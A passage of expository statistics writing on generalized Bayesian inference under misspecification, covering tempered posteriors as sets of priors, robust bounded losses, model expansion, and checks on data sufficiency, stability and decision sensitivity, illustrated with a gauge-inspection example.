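For the drifted gauge and law 2, the best mixture puts two thirds of the weight on "good" and one third on "bad", and it predicts readings perfectly. But every reading came from one bad batch, so the two thirds is not the probability that the batch is good. The method suits an inspector who wants to predict readings, but it would mislead one who has to accept or reject the batch.

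### A tempered posterior as a set of priors

Rodemann, Augustin and de Heide (2023), in *Interpreting Generalized Bayesian Inference By Generalized Bayesian Inference*, connect tempering to credal sets. With ℓ(θ) for the likelihood and π(θ) for the prior,

ℓ(θ)^η π(θ) = ℓ(θ) × [π(θ) ℓ(θ)^(η−1)].

The tempered posterior is therefore the ordinary posterior for a different prior, the rescaled term in square brackets. Letting η range between 0 and 1 gives a set of such priors and a matching set of posteriors.

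Under law 2, the four readings have likelihood 0.1029 for a good batch and 0.0384 for a bad one. With η = 0.5, the new prior probability of a good batch is 0.379 instead of 0.5. Ordinary updating then gives a posterior probability of 0.621, the same as tempering. As η increases from 0 to 1, the new prior rises from 0.272 to 0.5 and the posterior from 0.5 to 0.728.

The new prior puts less weight on the parameter values that the data favour. Rodemann and colleagues interpret it as the prior with which an analyst using ordinary Bayes would have avoided the failure. It therefore shows which parameter values caused the failure. But nobody could have stated this prior in advance, because it depends on the data.

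The set also represents less uncertainty than a set of likelihoods would, because law 2 is its only likelihood. Under it, the chance that the next reading is high ranges from 0.55 to 0.618, whereas under the hull of the three laws that chance can reach 0.765. In the poster of the same work, Rodemann and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether the set of priors could speed up SafeBayes, which must compute a new posterior for every power and every observation.

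### Robust losses

Another correction limits how much one observation can count. The analyst replaces the negative log-likelihood with a loss L that measures how badly θ fits an observation:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × exp[−η Σ L(θ, yᵢ)].

With L = −log p(yᵢ | θ), this is the tempered posterior. Zecchin, Park and colleagues, in *Robust PACm*, replace the logarithm with

logₜ(p) = (p^(1−t) − 1) / (1 − t),

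which approaches the ordinary logarithm as t approaches 1. For t below 1, the loss −logₜ(p) can never exceed 1/(1 − t). Under a normal model with variance 1, a measurement 10 units from the centre has an ordinary loss of 51. With t = 0.5 its loss is 2, compared with 0.74 for a measurement at the centre.

Zecchin and colleagues also score mixtures of several parameter values instead of single values, to deal with misspecification as well as outliers. In their illustration, the clean data have several peaks, the model is a single normal distribution, and there is one outlier. They report the total variation distance between the fitted and clean distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. It was 0.59 for ordinary Bayesian learning and 0.35 for the mixtures. Adding the bounded loss reduced it to between 0.19 and 0.30.

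However, the bounded loss distorts probabilities, even in clean data. For a gauge that reads high 75% of the time, the prediction with the smallest average loss gives a high reading a probability of 0.77 at t = 0.9 and 0.90 at t = 0.5. An analyst who needs accurate probabilities should keep t close to 1 or correct the probabilities afterwards.

In *Conformity-Based Bayesian Projective Prediction*, Roy and Ghosh (2026) build robustness into a point prediction. They choose the value that least changes the model's predictions of the observations when it replaces each observation in turn. With a suitable measure of change, an outlier has a bounded effect on the chosen value. The method gives a single number, so it suits an analyst who doesn't need a distribution.

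### A larger model

The analyst can also put the doubt about the likelihood into the model as another parameter. With λ for the uncertain feature,

posterior(θ, λ) ∝ prior(θ) × prior(λ) × p(y | θ, λ).

For measurement errors, λ might be the degrees of freedom of a Student t, which approaches the normal as λ increases. For the gauge, the inspector could let the chance of a high reading be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8 for a good batch and from 0.2 to 0.5 for a bad one, with all values equally probable beforehand. The predicted chance of a high reading is then 0.63 after the four readings, 0.72 after 30 highs in 40, and 0.75 after 3,000 in 4,000. The larger model ends up with the same prediction as stacking, and its posterior also shows how uncertain the chance still is.

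Riha and colleagues (2026), in *To select or not to select*, compared using the larger model with four alternatives in simulations where an effect might or might not exist. The alternatives were selecting a model by marginal likelihood, selecting one by leave-one-out prediction, averaging the models, and stacking them. Using the larger model had the best expected performance over the effect sizes they considered, although it could overfit when the effect was small. Selection by marginal likelihood was prone to larger losses. In the main comparison the larger model had the true structure, so the result supports expanding a model in the right direction. A larger model does not protect against departures that the analyst left out of it.

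### Testing whether one distribution will do

A single corrected distribution works best when the analyst makes many predictions, sees the outcomes, and can expect the source of the data to stay the same. A set of plausible likelihoods is better when data are few, the source may shift, or a single error would do serious harm. The analyst can check each of these conditions.

To check whether there are enough data, the analyst can resample the observations with replacement, keeping the sample size the same, and recompute the stacked prediction each time. If the results spread across most of the hull, there are not yet enough data to tell which point is best. For the gauge, a simple interval for the frequency of highs gives the same information. After 30 highs in 40, a 95% interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.88, which covers nearly all of the hull's range of 0.596 to 0.800, so reporting 0.750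 alone would hide the uncertainty. After 3,000 highs in 4,000, the interval is 0.737 to 0.763, and a single number is adequate for predicting this batch.

The feedback must also be about the quantity that the decision depends on. After 60 highs in 100 readings from the drifted gauge, stacking puts about four fifths of the weight on law 3 and the rest on law 2. It predicts a high reading with probability 0.61, close to the true 0.60, and would keep scoring well on new readings. But both laws make it highly probable that the batch is good, when it is actually bad. An inspector who judges batches needs records of batches that someone later established to be good or bad.

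Testing for stability requires splitting the data by time or by source. For a split by time, the analyst chooses the weights on the earlier data, scores them on the later data, and compares the result with that from random splits. Suppose 1,560 of the 3,000 highs fall in the first 2,000 readings and 1,440 in the last 2,000. The frequency fell from 0.78 to 0.72, a drop of more than four standard errors, so the gauge or the batch has changed. Stacking on all the data still gives 0.75, which fits neither half, while the hull contains both frequencies. If the data come from several sources, leaving out one source at a time shows how well the weights work on a new source. Passing either test shows only that past changes were harmless, so an analyst who expects a new supplier or instrument still has a reason to keep the set.

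To judge how much errors matter, the analyst finds the best action under every vertex of the set. If it is always the same, using the set doesn't change the decision. After 30 highs in 40, a ticket that pays 1 on a high reading is worth buying at a price of 0.55 under all three laws. At 0.72, averaging, stacking and the larger model all lead to buying, but the ticket loses 0.02 on average under law 2 and 0.124 under law 3.

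Whether that loss matters depends on how the inspector bets. If law 3 were true, an inspector who bought one ticket on each new reading would lose about 6 in total over about 50 readings, and by then would see that the frequency of highs was well short of 0.75. An inspector who buys 10,000 tickets on a single reading has an expected loss of 1,240 under law 3 and can't adjust the bet after seeing the outcome.
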